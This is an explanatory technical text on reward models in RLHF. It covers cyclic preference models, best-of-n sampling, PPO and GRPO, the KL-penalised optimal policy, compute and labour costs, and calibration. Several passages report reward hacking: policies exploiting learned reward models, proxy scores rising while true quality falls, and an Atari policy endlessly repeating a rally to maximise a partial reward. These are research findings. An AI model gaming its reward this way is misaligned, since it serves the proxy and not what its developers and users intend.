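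Giving each output several scores does not by itself allow cycles. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites ArmoRM, a 2024 reward model with several scores, and notes that systems like it still combine the scores into one value to make a decision. These single values always form a ranking, which cannot contain a cycle. The imaginary rater above produced a cycle by counting how many qualities each output won on, rather than adding up scores.

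### Comparing two outputs directly

A pairwise model, which processes both outputs together, can represent a cycle in which A is preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, because its prediction for A and C doesn't have to follow from its predictions for the other two pairs.

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares a pairwise model with a Bradley–Terry model trained from the same language model and data. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the pairwise model got 94.8% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs right, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley–Terry model. With 2 billion parameters, the figures were 80.7% and 74.2%. On chat and safety, the two models scored within two points of each other at both sizes. Dong's team reported a similar pattern, but several researchers worked on both projects, so the two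 results are not fully independent.

This advantage may come from giving the network both answers at once, which lets it compare them at the point where they differ. It probably has little to do with cycles, since each reasoning pair has a known better answer and there is little reason to expect cyclic preferences about such pairs.

Ye and colleagues also suggest that cycles may help explain why Bradley–Terry models are only about 70% accurate in practice. But ordinary disagreement between labellers, as in the InstructGPT project, could produce a similar figure without any cycles.

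A pairwise model needs 36 runs of the network to compare every pair among nine outputs, while a model that scores each output separately needs nine. The pairwise model's result also depends on the order of the two outputs. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the way language models treat earlier and later tokens differently. They found that shuffling the order during training reduced the problem but left the predictions highly asymmetric.

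The General Preference Model processes each output separately but gives it a list of numbers (a vector) instead of one score. A fixed formula then combines two vectors into a preference. In the simplest version, each output is a point on a circle, and the preference for A over B is the sine of the angle from A to B. Swapping the outputs only reverses the sign, so their order doesn't affect which one is preferred.

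Three points spaced evenly around the circle form a cycle. The angle from each point to the next is 120 degrees. The sine of that angle is 0.87, which the logistic function converts to a preference of 70%. This reproduces the cycle that a single scale could not represent, and nine outputs still need only nine runs of the network. The full model uses more dimensions and weights them according to the prompt. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) connects the formula to older work in utility theory that already allowed cycles.

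Fitting Bradley–Terry scores to a fixed list of items is a concave problem, meaning roughly that a program that keeps improving the fit will reach the best fit. Makhijani and Ugander proved that no model that can represent cycles has this property. This limitation matters less for reward models, because fitting a neural network isn't a concave problem even with the Bradley–Terry formula.

Zhang and colleagues tested their model on four sets of cycles constructed from UltraFeedback, a public dataset with separate ratings of outputs for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. The model predicted 100% of the preferences correctly, compared with 50% to 63% for a Bradley–Terry model. Any ranking of three outputs in a cycle gets at least one of the three pairs wrong, so a single score could not have exceeded about 67%. The test confirms that the model can represent cycles, but the researchers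 had not observed these cycles in people's choices, so the result does not indicate how common cycles are.

The evidence on ordinary comparisons is mixed. In Zhang's tests on RewardBench, the best version of the General Preference Model beat Bradley–Terry by 82.3% to 74.9% with a base model of 2 billion parameters, but only by 91.9% to 90.6% with 8 billion. The team also used both kinds of model to refine a language model and had GPT-4 Turbo judge the results. The General Preference Model led to a higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but also to longer answers. Bradley–Terry was ahead in 10 of the 12 after the win rates were adjusted for length.

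Huang and colleagues found that a circle cannot represent an output that beats all three members of a cycle. Such an output would need all three to lie within the half-circle ahead of it, but they are spread around the whole circle. Extra dimensions make it possible to represent this output, but the team proved that for any fixed number of dimensions, there is still some cycle whose members cannot all be beaten by a single output. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score difference to the cyclic term. The cyclic term is bounded, so a large enough score difference can always override it.

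Huang and colleagues compared the three approaches on RewardBench 2, a harder test in which the model usually has to pick the best of four outputs. Among models with 8 billion parameters, Bradley–Terry scored 70.10%, the best General Preference Model 70.08% and the best hybrid 70.95%. They emphasise the hybrid's lead on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.51% and the other two 73.53%. All the percentages for that part of the test are whole multiples of 1/102, which suggests that the lead is a single question.

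## Using the score to refine the generative model

Developers can use a reward model's scores to choose among several outputs, which leaves the generative model unchanged, or to select examples for further fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning usually changes the generative model most, because training repeatedly adjusts it based on the scores of its new outputs.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

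In best-of-n sampling, also called rejection sampling or reranking, the generative model writes *n* outputs for the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Stiennon's team used this method to compare reward models with ROUGE and found that, as *n* grew, summaries chosen by ROUGE stopped improving sooner than those chosen by a reward model.

Although the model's weights stay the same, selection changes which outputs people see. KL divergence measures the size of that change in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. For best-of-n there is an exact formula, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used in their experiments:

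KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

For *n* = 16, this gives 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.8 nats.

The formula follows from how selection changes each output's probability. Suppose an output scores higher than a share *u* of the model's outputs for the prompt. The system keeps it only if the other *n* − 1 samples all score lower, which happens with probability *u*ⁿ⁻¹. Any of the *n* samples could be the one it keeps, so selection multiplies the output's original probability by *n* × *u*ⁿ⁻¹. With 16 samples, the model's best output becomes 16 times as likely, while an output of middling score becomes about 2,000 times less likely. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the outputs the system keeps, which gives the formula above if no two outputs have the same score.

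Because the formula grows with the logarithm of *n*, large changes require very many samples. Gao and colleagues used up to 60,000 samples to reach about 10 nats. Best-of-n also has to generate all *n* outputs for every new request, and it can't select a good answer that the model never writes.

The same kind of selection works for whole models and prompts. Ouyang's team used reward-model scores to choose the final version of their supervised model. After one pass through the data, the model stopped getting better at predicting labellers' answers it had not seen, but its reward scores and human ratings kept rising, so the team made 16 passes. Two of the researchers also competed, for an hour each, to find the best text to place before a prompt so that the original GPT-3 would follow instructions. The winning text was the one that gave GPT-3's answers the highest reward score.

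### Fine-tuning on the best-scored outputs

Developers can make the effect of selection permanent by training the generative model on the selected outputs. They sample several outputs for each of many prompts, keep those with the highest scores, and fine-tune the model on them as they would on examples written by people. If the model learned the best-of-16 outputs perfectly, a single sample from it would be as good as the best of 16 from the old model. The new model can then generate outputs for another round. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this kind of repeated filtering as one of the main uses of reward models, and notes that the filter can also work on single steps of a solution.

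The filter can use other criteria besides a reward model's score. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on a language model from StepFun, describes a stage in which specialist models generate solutions and the team rejects those with faults such as mixing languages. A single model then learns from the rest. The team considered this more stable and efficient than using reinforcement learning to combine the specialists' abilities.

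Fine-tuning on selected outputs does not use the rejected ones. It also treats every selected output as equally good, even if one barely passed the filter and another scored far above it. Reinforcement learning uses the scores of all the outputs, and can make good outputs more likely and poor ones less likely.

### One update of reinforcement learning

For each prompt in a batch, the policy writes an output and the reward model scores it. Training then subtracts the KL penalty:

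reward = *r* − β × log(π / π_ref)

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π is the probability the policy assigns to the whole output, and π_ref is the probability the reference model assigns to it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the policy writes a summary that scores 1.2 and is 7.4 times as likely to write it as the reference model. The natural logarithm of 7.4 is about 2, so with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.2 and the reward is 1.0. A second summary scores only 1.1, but the policy is less likely than the reference model to write it, with a log-ratio of −1. The penalty becomes a bonus of 0.1, so the reward is 1.2, higher than the first summary's. The log-ratio averaged over everything the policy writes equals the KL divergence, which is never negative.

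The log-ratio of a whole output is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so Ouyang and colleagues could apply the penalty to each token while giving the score only at the end of the output.

Training calculates how each of the policy's weights affects the probability of the tokens it generated. It then changes the weights to make those tokens more probable if the reward was higher than expected and less probable if it was lower. The difference between the reward and the expected reward is called the advantage. If summaries of a post usually receive a reward of 1.5, a summary that receives 1.0 has an advantage of −0.5 and should become less probable. Subtracting the expected reward makes the updates much less noisy without changing their average direction.

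### What PPO and GRPO do with the score

PPO takes the expected reward from the value function, which gives a new estimate at each token. Different parts of the same summary can therefore have different advantages, even though they share one score.

PPO also limits how much the policy learns from one batch. For each token, it takes the ratio between the token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote the output. The objective is the smaller of two quantities:

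ratio × advantage, and (ratio limited to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε) × advantage

With ε = 0.2, if a token had a 10% chance when the policy wrote it, the objective gives no further benefit for raising that chance above 12% during that batch, however large the token's advantage. This limit is measured against the policy that generated the batch, whereas the KL penalty is measured against the reference model from the start of training. Gao and colleagues point out that the limit also slows the policy's movement away from its starting point by keeping each update small.

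Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) write in *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* that PPO lets a developer make several updates from one batch without the policy collapsing. But they add that the value function uses memory and computing time, and can give inaccurate estimates for long outputs.

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) does without the value function. The policy writes a group of outputs for the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) gives this as the main difference from PPO, and GRPO keeps PPO's limit on the probability ratio. *GLM-5* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gives the formula for the advantage of each output in a group:

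advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If four summaries score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 0.71. The best summary gets an advantage of 1.41, the worst gets −1.41, and the other two get 0. Every token in a summary gets the same advantage, so GRPO doesn't identify which words produced the score.

GRPO suits a Bradley–Terry reward model in one respect, because it compares scores only within a prompt, where their differences are meaningful. But it also divides by the standard deviation of those scores, which removes the scale of the gaps. Rewards of 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 produce the same advantages as 2, 1, 1 and 0, so training reacts just as strongly when the reward model gives the outputs nearly equal scores.

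*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* tested one way of giving GRPO more information than a single score. The team trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with a preference model that has several dimensions, calculating the advantage separately in each. In the team's own comparison, the trained model reached a length-adjusted win rate of 56.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which a language model judges answers. GRPO with an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model reached 41.9%.

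### The policy that training aims for

PPO and GRPO are ways of searching for a policy with a high average reward after the penalty. If the search could succeed completely, the best policy would have a simple form. Its probability for each output *y* would be:

π*(*y*) = π_ref(*y*) × exp(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an amount that grows exponentially with the score, then divides the results by *Z*, a constant for each prompt that makes them add up to 1.

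The policy π* has the highest average reward once the penalty is included. For any policy π, that average equals β log *Z* minus β times the KL divergence of π from π*. The first term is the same for every policy, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise.

For two outputs that are equally likely under the reference model and whose scores differ by 1, the formula gives these results:

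| β | Odds in favour of the better output | Probability of the better output | KL divergence from the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% | 0.03 nats |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% | 0.11 nats |
| 0.5 | 7.4 to 1 | 88% | 0.33 nats |
| 0.1 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% | 0.69 nats |

At β = 1, the policy produces the better output as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts raters would choose it. At lower values of β, it produces the better output more often, so the policy can almost always produce an output that only 73% of raters prefer.

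The policy's probabilities also depend on the reference model's. If the reference model produced the worse output 100 times as often as the better one, the odds at β = 0.5 would be 7.4 to 100, and the policy would still produce the worse output 93% of the time. An output with zero probability under the reference model keeps zero probability whatever its score. Doubling the scores has the same effect as halving β, so β can only be interpreted relative to the scale of the reward model's scores.

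Real training doesn't reach this optimum. Developers stop after a limited number of updates, and a network can't set the probability of each output independently, because the same weights affect all of them. The formula is still useful for understanding what the penalty does. Direct Preference Optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, is derived from it.

Stopping training early also limits how far the policy moves, and may work as well as the penalty. Gao and colleagues tested this using a large reward model in place of human judges to measure "true" quality cheaply. At a given distance from the policy's starting point, the penalty raised the score from the reward model used in training but did not change true quality. They warned that this result might depend on their settings, and ran their other reinforcement-learning experiments without a penalty.

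The same experiments showed that reinforcement learning moves the policy much further than best-of-n does for the same improvement. The same number of nats therefore represents different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same reward-model score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak of true quality before quality began to fall.

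### The results that established the method

Stiennon's team measured how often people preferred a model's summary to the Reddit poster's own. Their 1.3-billion-parameter policy won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. Their 6.7-billion-parameter policy did even better. Labellers rated summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality and gave this larger policy's summaries the top score 45% of the time, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the posters' own summaries.

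Some of this improvement came from length, because reinforcement learning had taught the models to write longer summaries, which can include more of the post. After the researchers controlled for length, people preferred the policies' summaries to the posters' about 5 percentage points less often, but they still preferred the larger policy's summaries about 65% of the time. Differences in length explained about a third of the larger policy's lead over the supervised model.

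The improvement also carried over to news articles. Without any training on news, the 6.7-billion-parameter policy summarised them almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries. However, the supervised models had learned from whatever summaries Reddit users happened to write. The team couldn't afford to collect as many high-quality summaries for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether labellers' time was better spent choosing between summaries than writing them.

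InstructGPT extended the result to general requests. Labellers preferred the outputs of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). When GPT-3 was prompted with examples of good behaviour, the figure fell to 71% (±4). They preferred InstructGPT to a supervised model of the same size about 73% of the time. This last comparison is the best guide to what the reward model and reinforcement learning added, because the supervised model had already learned from the labellers' written answers.

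People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the labellers who produced it. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the prompt, InstructGPT invented information in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But reinforcement learning made the model worse at some things that GPT-3 could already do, including answering questions about a passage and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they mixed in updates on the original pretraining text, so that the policy had to keep predicting ordinary text while it learned to score highly. The full objective adds one term to the penalised reward:

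average of [*r* − β log(π / π_ref)] + γ × average log-probability of pretraining text

The number γ sets the weight of the pretraining text. The extra term greatly reduced the losses in performance, and labellers liked the outputs just as much. The name InstructGPT usually refers to models trained with this mixture.

### Which developers still train against a reward model

Reinforcement learning no longer always uses a reward model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a 2025 reasoning model, using GRPO and rules that checked the answer and its format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the team avoided a neural reward model because the policy might learn to exploit it in large-scale training. Rule-based checks work for mathematics and code, but not for tasks like improving a cover letter.

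For requests like that, several developers still use a learned judge. NVIDIA describes this in its reports on *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), and the reports on GLM-5 and Step 3.5 Flash describe similar stages. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the policy itself is the judge. All these developers release their models' weights, so their training methods are only weak evidence of what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do now.

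| Report | Where the learned judge comes in | Tasks | What produces the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GLM-5* | General stage, after reasoning and agent tasks | Writing, question answering, role-play, translation and others | Rules, reward models that score the whole output, and generative reward models |
| *Step 3.5 Flash* | Part of reinforcement learning, alongside checkable tasks | Tasks with no checkable answer | A generative reward model that compares each output with a fixed one |
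| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | RLHF stage, after training on checkable tasks | Conversation, including safety | A generative reward model that compares every pair of outputs |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training of specialist models | Tasks that are hard to verify | The policy itself, following a written rubric |

A generative reward model writes out a judgement in words before giving a verdict. The scalar reward model of the InstructGPT period, which returns only a number, has become less prominent in these recipes. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites several studies in which generative reward models performed better on unfamiliar outputs, which makes them harder for a policy to exploit. The GLM-5 team agreed that scalar models are easier to exploit but kept them in the mixture because they are efficient and their scores vary less between runs.

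NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super with RLHF after two other stages of reinforcement learning, one on tasks with checkable answers and one on software engineering. It used RLHF to improve how well the model follows instructions and how pleasant it is to use. The GLM-5 team also ran its general stage late, but found that training for one goal after another could erode earlier skills, so it finished by training the model to match the versions of itself saved at the end of the earlier stages.

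Human comparisons still feed into several of these systems. NVIDIA built its reward model by training a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model from Alibaba on HelpSteer3, votes by LMArena visitors and synthetic safety data. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, this model generates reasoning about the strengths and weaknesses of two outputs, scores each for helpfulness and ranks them. It compares every pair of outputs for a prompt, so eight outputs would require 28 comparisons. Further adjustments to the reward account for length and favour concise answers if they are good enough.

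StepFun's method needs only one comparison per output. Its reward model estimates how likely each output is to beat a fixed reference answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns this estimate into a win rate that serves as the reward. StepFun trained the reward model on pairs, using a loss much like the one for scalar models. The team lowers the reward for overly long outputs and sets it to zero for outputs that contain invented citations, overconfident claims or a mixture of languages.

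StepFun also kept a value function, unlike the teams that use GRPO, and added a KL penalty only in the final stage, with a coefficient of 0.001. A penalty that weak would hardly restrain the policy if training reached the theoretical optimum, where a gap of 0.01 in win rate would make one of two otherwise equally likely outputs about 22,000 times as probable as the other. The GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty from its reasoning stage so that the model would improve faster.

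DeepSeek-V4 departs furthest from the original pipeline. The team gave up scalar reward models and trained each specialist model to judge outputs as well as write them, using rubrics and a small number of human annotations. DeepSeek argues that the model's ability to reason also makes it a better judge. More than ten of these specialists then served as teachers for the final model, which wrote its own outputs and learned to match the teachers' probabilities for each token, so the scores shaped it only indirectly.

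## What the second model saves and what it still costs

A reward model can save work in three ways. It makes most of the judgements that people would otherwise make during reinforcement learning. It helps developers improve a pretrained model for less than the cost of pretraining another. With best-of-n sampling, it also improves outputs without further training of the generative model. These savings differ greatly in size, and each still requires some human work or computation.

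### The 2017 experiments

Christiano and colleagues noted that reinforcement-learning systems like theirs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and wanted to cut the human share of the work by several orders of magnitude. They tested their method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. Each already had a reward function, which they withheld from the policy and used only to measure how well it had learned.

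The team also removed less obvious clues. It blacked out the score in the games. It stopped ending a robot's attempt when the robot fell over, because an early ending would have revealed that falling was bad.

Contractors read a short description of each task and then compared pairs of clips lasting one to two seconds, choosing the clip "in which better things happen". On average, they took three to five seconds per pair. The team used 700 human comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time.

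People gave feedback on less than 1% of the policy's experience. In the Atari experiments, each policy played for 50 million steps, or about 930 hours at 15 steps per second. The 5,500 pairs of clips that people compared total about 5 hours, or 0.55% of that time. The team estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and a day of computing cost about $25. Paying someone the same wage to watch all 930 hours would have cost about $6,700.

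On the robot tasks, policies trained with 700 labels nearly matched policies trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. Christiano and colleagues also tried synthetic labels from a program that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 of these, the policies did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually comes just before success, which makes a task easier to learn.

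The Atari results were more mixed. With 3,300 synthetic labels, policies matched or came close to true-reward training on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, they came close but learned more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they never matched true-reward training. Policies trained on human labels often did about as well as those trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

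Training on human feedback worked better than training on the true reward in Enduro, a driving game in which the player scores by passing other cars. A policy that starts with random moves rarely passes a car, so it rarely earns a reward. The contractors tended to favour any progress towards passing a car, which gave the policy something to learn from much earlier.

For behaviours that had no reward function, the researchers gave the feedback themselves. The backflips took 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, and another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg from 800. The evidence for these behaviours is video, since there was no true reward to measure them against. On the standard tasks, each result with human labels comes from a single run, so those results are less certain than the ones with synthetic labels.

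### Compute compared with pretraining

Language models required much more computing. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to one graphics processor running for 320 days, to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter summariser with reinforcement learning. Collecting the comparisons took labellers thousands of hours.

This training still takes little compute compared with pretraining a large model. Ouyang and colleagues measured the compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day's work at a million billion operations per second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For the 175-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning took 4.9 and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining figure. They concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending more on this kind of training was a better investment than building larger models.

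Part of this saving comes from fine-tuning in general, since supervised fine-tuning was cheaper still.

Whether the 1.6% ratio still holds depends on the kind of model. Developers now report the cost of post-training, meaning all training after pretraining, in several ways. DeepSeek gives figures for two models in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) gives a detailed breakdown for Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The family includes an "Instruct" model, which answers directly, and a "Think" model, which writes out long reasoning first. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) makes a claim about a programming model.

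| Model | Training counted | Size relative to pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning | 1.6% of operations |
| DeepSeek-V3 | All post-training | 0.2% of GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 Instruct, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning, final run | 0.5% of GPU-hours |
| Olmo 3 Think, 32 billion parameters | Reinforcement learning, final run | 9.1% of GPU-hours |
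| DeepSeek-V3.2 | All post-training | More than 10% of cost |
| Composer 1.5 | All post-training | More than 100% of compute |

The old ratio still roughly holds for models that answer directly, but not for reasoning models. Olmo 3 Think's outputs averaged more than 10,000 tokens during reinforcement learning, and Morrison and colleagues found that generating them used 87% of the energy in the training specific to that model. The DeepSeek-V3 figure leaves out a related cost, because that model learned some of its reasoning from outputs of the separate R1 series.

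Cursor published no underlying numbers for Composer 1.5. For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor says that 85% of the compute went into "additional training and RL" on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. If the total includes Kimi's own pretraining, the later training took more than five times as much compute as the pretraining. Both figures come from a company promoting its product.

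Compute figures for final runs also leave out failed runs and experiments. When Morrison and colleagues counted everything except the generation of synthetic data, reinforcement learning took 1.4 million GPU-hours, or 17% of the compute for the whole Olmo 3 project.

GPU-hours can overstate reinforcement learning's share of computation, because processors spend more time idle during reinforcement learning than during pretraining. Epoch AI, which researches AI development, assumes that processors reach 5% to 20% of their maximum speed in reinforcement learning and 15% to 35% in pretraining. At the midpoints of those ranges, Olmo 3 Think's 9.1% of GPU-hours would be about 4.6% of operations.

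Reward models account for very little of this growth. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning used rewards that a program could verify, and Cursor trains on programming tasks. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a broad shift among developers, who made little progress by scaling up pretraining further and have turned to applying large amounts of reinforcement learning to pretrained models.

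More reinforcement learning can't always replace more pretraining. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) divided fixed amounts of compute between the two. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the total budget grew. For larger models, extra reinforcement learning hardly changed the chance that at least one of 16 attempts would be correct, and sometimes lowered it slightly, while extra pretraining could help more.

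Developers also have to divide the compute budget for reinforcement learning. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) separates it into generating outputs, updating the policy and evaluating the reward. A larger policy uses more compute per token, so the same budget allows fewer outputs or updates. Wilhelm recommends that papers report this division along with the total.

### A worked budget

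A rough budget for a project like InstructGPT shows where the human saving comes from. Ouyang's team drew about 256,000 outputs in each reinforcement-learning run. The other human figures here are assumptions:

- The reward model needs 50,000 comparisons, which lies between the sizes of the NVIDIA and Reddit datasets described earlier.
- Each judgement takes 3 minutes, whether a person compares two outputs or scores one.
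- Labour costs $20 an hour, so each judgement costs $1. This excludes recruitment, training and management.

| Approach | Human judgements | Hours of labour | Labour cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare outputs once to fit a reward model | 50,000 | 2,500 | $50,000 |
| Score every output in one run | 256,000 | 12,800 | $256,000 |
| Score every output in 12 runs | 3,072,000 | 153,600 | $3,072,000 |

For a single run, the reward model reduces the labour cost only about fivefold. If scoring one output takes half as long as comparing two, the saving falls to about 2.6-fold. The saving is much larger when a team reuses the reward model, because further runs need no new labels. A team could realistically do twelve runs, since Olmo 3's developers spent about 12 times as much GPU time on reinforcement learning overall as on the final runs.

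Human scoring would also hold up training, because each batch must be scored before the policy can produce the next. Forty labellers would take eight 40-hour weeks to score one run. The same people could make the 50,000 comparisons in about a week and a half, before the run began.

Computing for the reward model would cost only about $20 in this example. Suppose the model has 6 billion parameters and each prompt and output together contain 1,000 tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter per token, and scoring takes two. Training it on 50,000 pairs and scoring 256,000 outputs would then take about 6.7 billion billion operations. The $20 estimate assumes an NVIDIA H800 processor running at 20% of its maximum speed, at the $2 per GPU-hour that the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* assumes. Failed attempts and a larger reward model would raise this, but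 labour would still cost far more.

Training the policy costs much more than scoring its outputs. InstructGPT's policy training used 60 petaflop/s-days, which would cost between about $15,000 and $58,000 on the same hardware, using Epoch AI's range for reinforcement learning. The comparisons and one run of policy training would therefore cost similar amounts, as they did in the Atari experiments. Labels written by a language model can be much cheaper than human ones, so using them could make the comparisons cost less than the training.

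Long outputs make human scoring far less practical. Olmo 3 Think's training processed about 18.7 billion tokens of output. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, people would need about 935,000 hours to read them once, at a cost of nearly $19 million. The run's GPU time would cost about $190,000 at $2 an hour. The training used programs to check the answers instead of human readers, but a developer training on tasks without checkable answers would need some other automatic judge.

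### Improving outputs without further training

Best-of-n sampling avoids training the policy, and a developer can change which outputs the system selects by replacing only the reward model. But people still have to compare outputs to train that model.

With enough requests, generating the extra outputs also takes more computing than reinforcement learning would have. Suppose a 175-billion-parameter model generates 16 outputs per request, a 6-billion-parameter reward model picks the best one, and the prompt and each output together total 500 tokens. Each request then needs about 2.7 million billion more operations than generating a single output. After about 1.9 million requests, the extra computing would equal InstructGPT's entire reinforcement-learning run.

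This comparison assumes that both methods improve the outputs equally, which may not be true. It still suggests that best-of-n suits experiments and products with few users, while a popular product can recover the cost of training fairly quickly. Fine-tuning on the selected outputs is a compromise, because the developer generates the extra samples during training and not for every request.

### Keeping the reward model up to date

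As the policy improves, it produces outputs unlike those that people judged. Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of collecting all the labels at the start of training. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels in this test were synthetic, so human mistakes can't explain the failure. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and the policy was trained to maximize that part.

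For this reason, the team's main method collected labels throughout training. The first comparisons, a quarter of the total on the robot tasks, came from a policy that moved at random. The labelling rate then fell, and on Atari it was about a tenth of its initial level after 45 million steps. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that newer ones had enough influence.

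Bai and colleagues at Anthropic applied a similar idea to a chatbot. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they added comparisons of replies from their best current policies to the old data, then trained new preference models and policies. They expected the preference model to be least reliable on very good replies, because its training data contained few of them. They expected a better policy to supply more. Reinforcement learning also makes a policy's replies less varied, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the new data from becoming too narrow.

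At the assumed price of $1 each, the cycle's 22,000 comparisons would cost about $4,400 a week in labour, plus the computing for the new preference models and policies. Crowdworkers preferred the new policies to those trained on the original data.

More data alone could have caused that improvement. To check, the researchers trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and equal numbers of comparisons. One policy was trained only on comparisons between replies from the initial model. The other's comparisons were split equally among replies from the initial model, replies selected by an early preference model, and replies from the policies in the weekly cycle. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

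This rules out the amount of data as the only explanation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weekly updates. A third of the mixture came from best-of-n selection, which doesn't require weekly retraining, and that third alone might have provided much of the benefit. Crowdworkers supplied both the training labels and the final judgements, so the test measured success by the standards of the group whose labels trained the model. The new comparisons covered only helpfulness, so the experiment provides little evidence about harmlessness.

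### How long a reward model can last

One reward model can serve several policies if they produce similar outputs. Ouyang and colleagues used the same reward model for policies of three sizes, from 1.3 billion to 175 billion parameters. This was a fairly easy case because all three started from GPT-3 models fine-tuned on the same written answers.

Dong and colleagues could not afford to collect new human feedback in each round of policy training, so they built a preference model from public datasets and reused it over several rounds. The model could label each new policy's outputs cheaply, but its mistakes could not be corrected without new human judgements.

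A reward model doesn't have to share the policy's origin either, as NVIDIA's Qwen-based one shows, although a difference in origin can reduce accuracy. None of these projects used one fixed reward model across several generations of generative models while checking with people that its scores stayed accurate. The evidence is therefore stronger for reusing a reward model among related models, for a limited number of rounds, than for reusing it indefinitely.

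The comparisons may stay useful longer than the reward model trained on them. In the worked budget, people's judgements cost $50,000 and fitting the network to them costs about $10. A team with a better language model can cheaply train a new reward model on its old comparisons, and add new ones where the latest policy's outputs differ most from earlier outputs. Anthropic kept its earlier comparisons in the training mixture, whereas the Atari system discarded all but the latest 3,000. Early Atari clips mostly showed nearly random play, so they may have become of little use in training a reward model to judge a skilled policy. An old comparison between two good chatbot replies could remain useful much longer.

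Refining a generative model with a reward model takes much less human work than having people score every output, and much less computation than pretraining a new model for each change. But each lasting change still means training the generative model further, and if its outputs change a lot, refinement also requires new human comparisons and a new reward model.

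## How accurate reward models are and what makes them better

A reward model's accuracy is the share of comparisons in which it gives a higher score to the output the labeller preferred. Developers measure it on comparisons held out of training, because a network can memorise the choices it trained on. InstructGPT's reward models were only 2.8 percentage points less accurate at predicting the choices of labellers who had contributed no training data than those of labellers who had, which suggests that the models had mostly learned preferences the two groups shared.

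### Accuracy and calibration

A reward model's accuracy depends only on which of two outputs it scores higher. The Bradley–Terry formula also turns the gap between the scores into a probability that people will prefer the higher-scoring output. The model is well calibrated if these probabilities match how often people actually prefer it. For example, across many pairs where the model predicts a 70% preference, people should choose the higher-scoring output about 70% of the time.

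A model can be accurate without being well calibrated. Suppose it scores one output 5 points above the other in each of 100 pairs, and people choose the higher-scoring output in 70 of them. Its accuracy is 70%, but a gap of 5 corresponds to a predicted preference of 99.3%, so the model is far too confident. Dividing all its scores by 5.9 would shrink each gap to 0.85, which corresponds to 70%. The accuracy would stay the same, but the average loss would fall from 1.51 to 0.61. A model that only guessed, giving both outputs the same score every time, would have a loss of 0.69, which is lower than the original model's 1.51.

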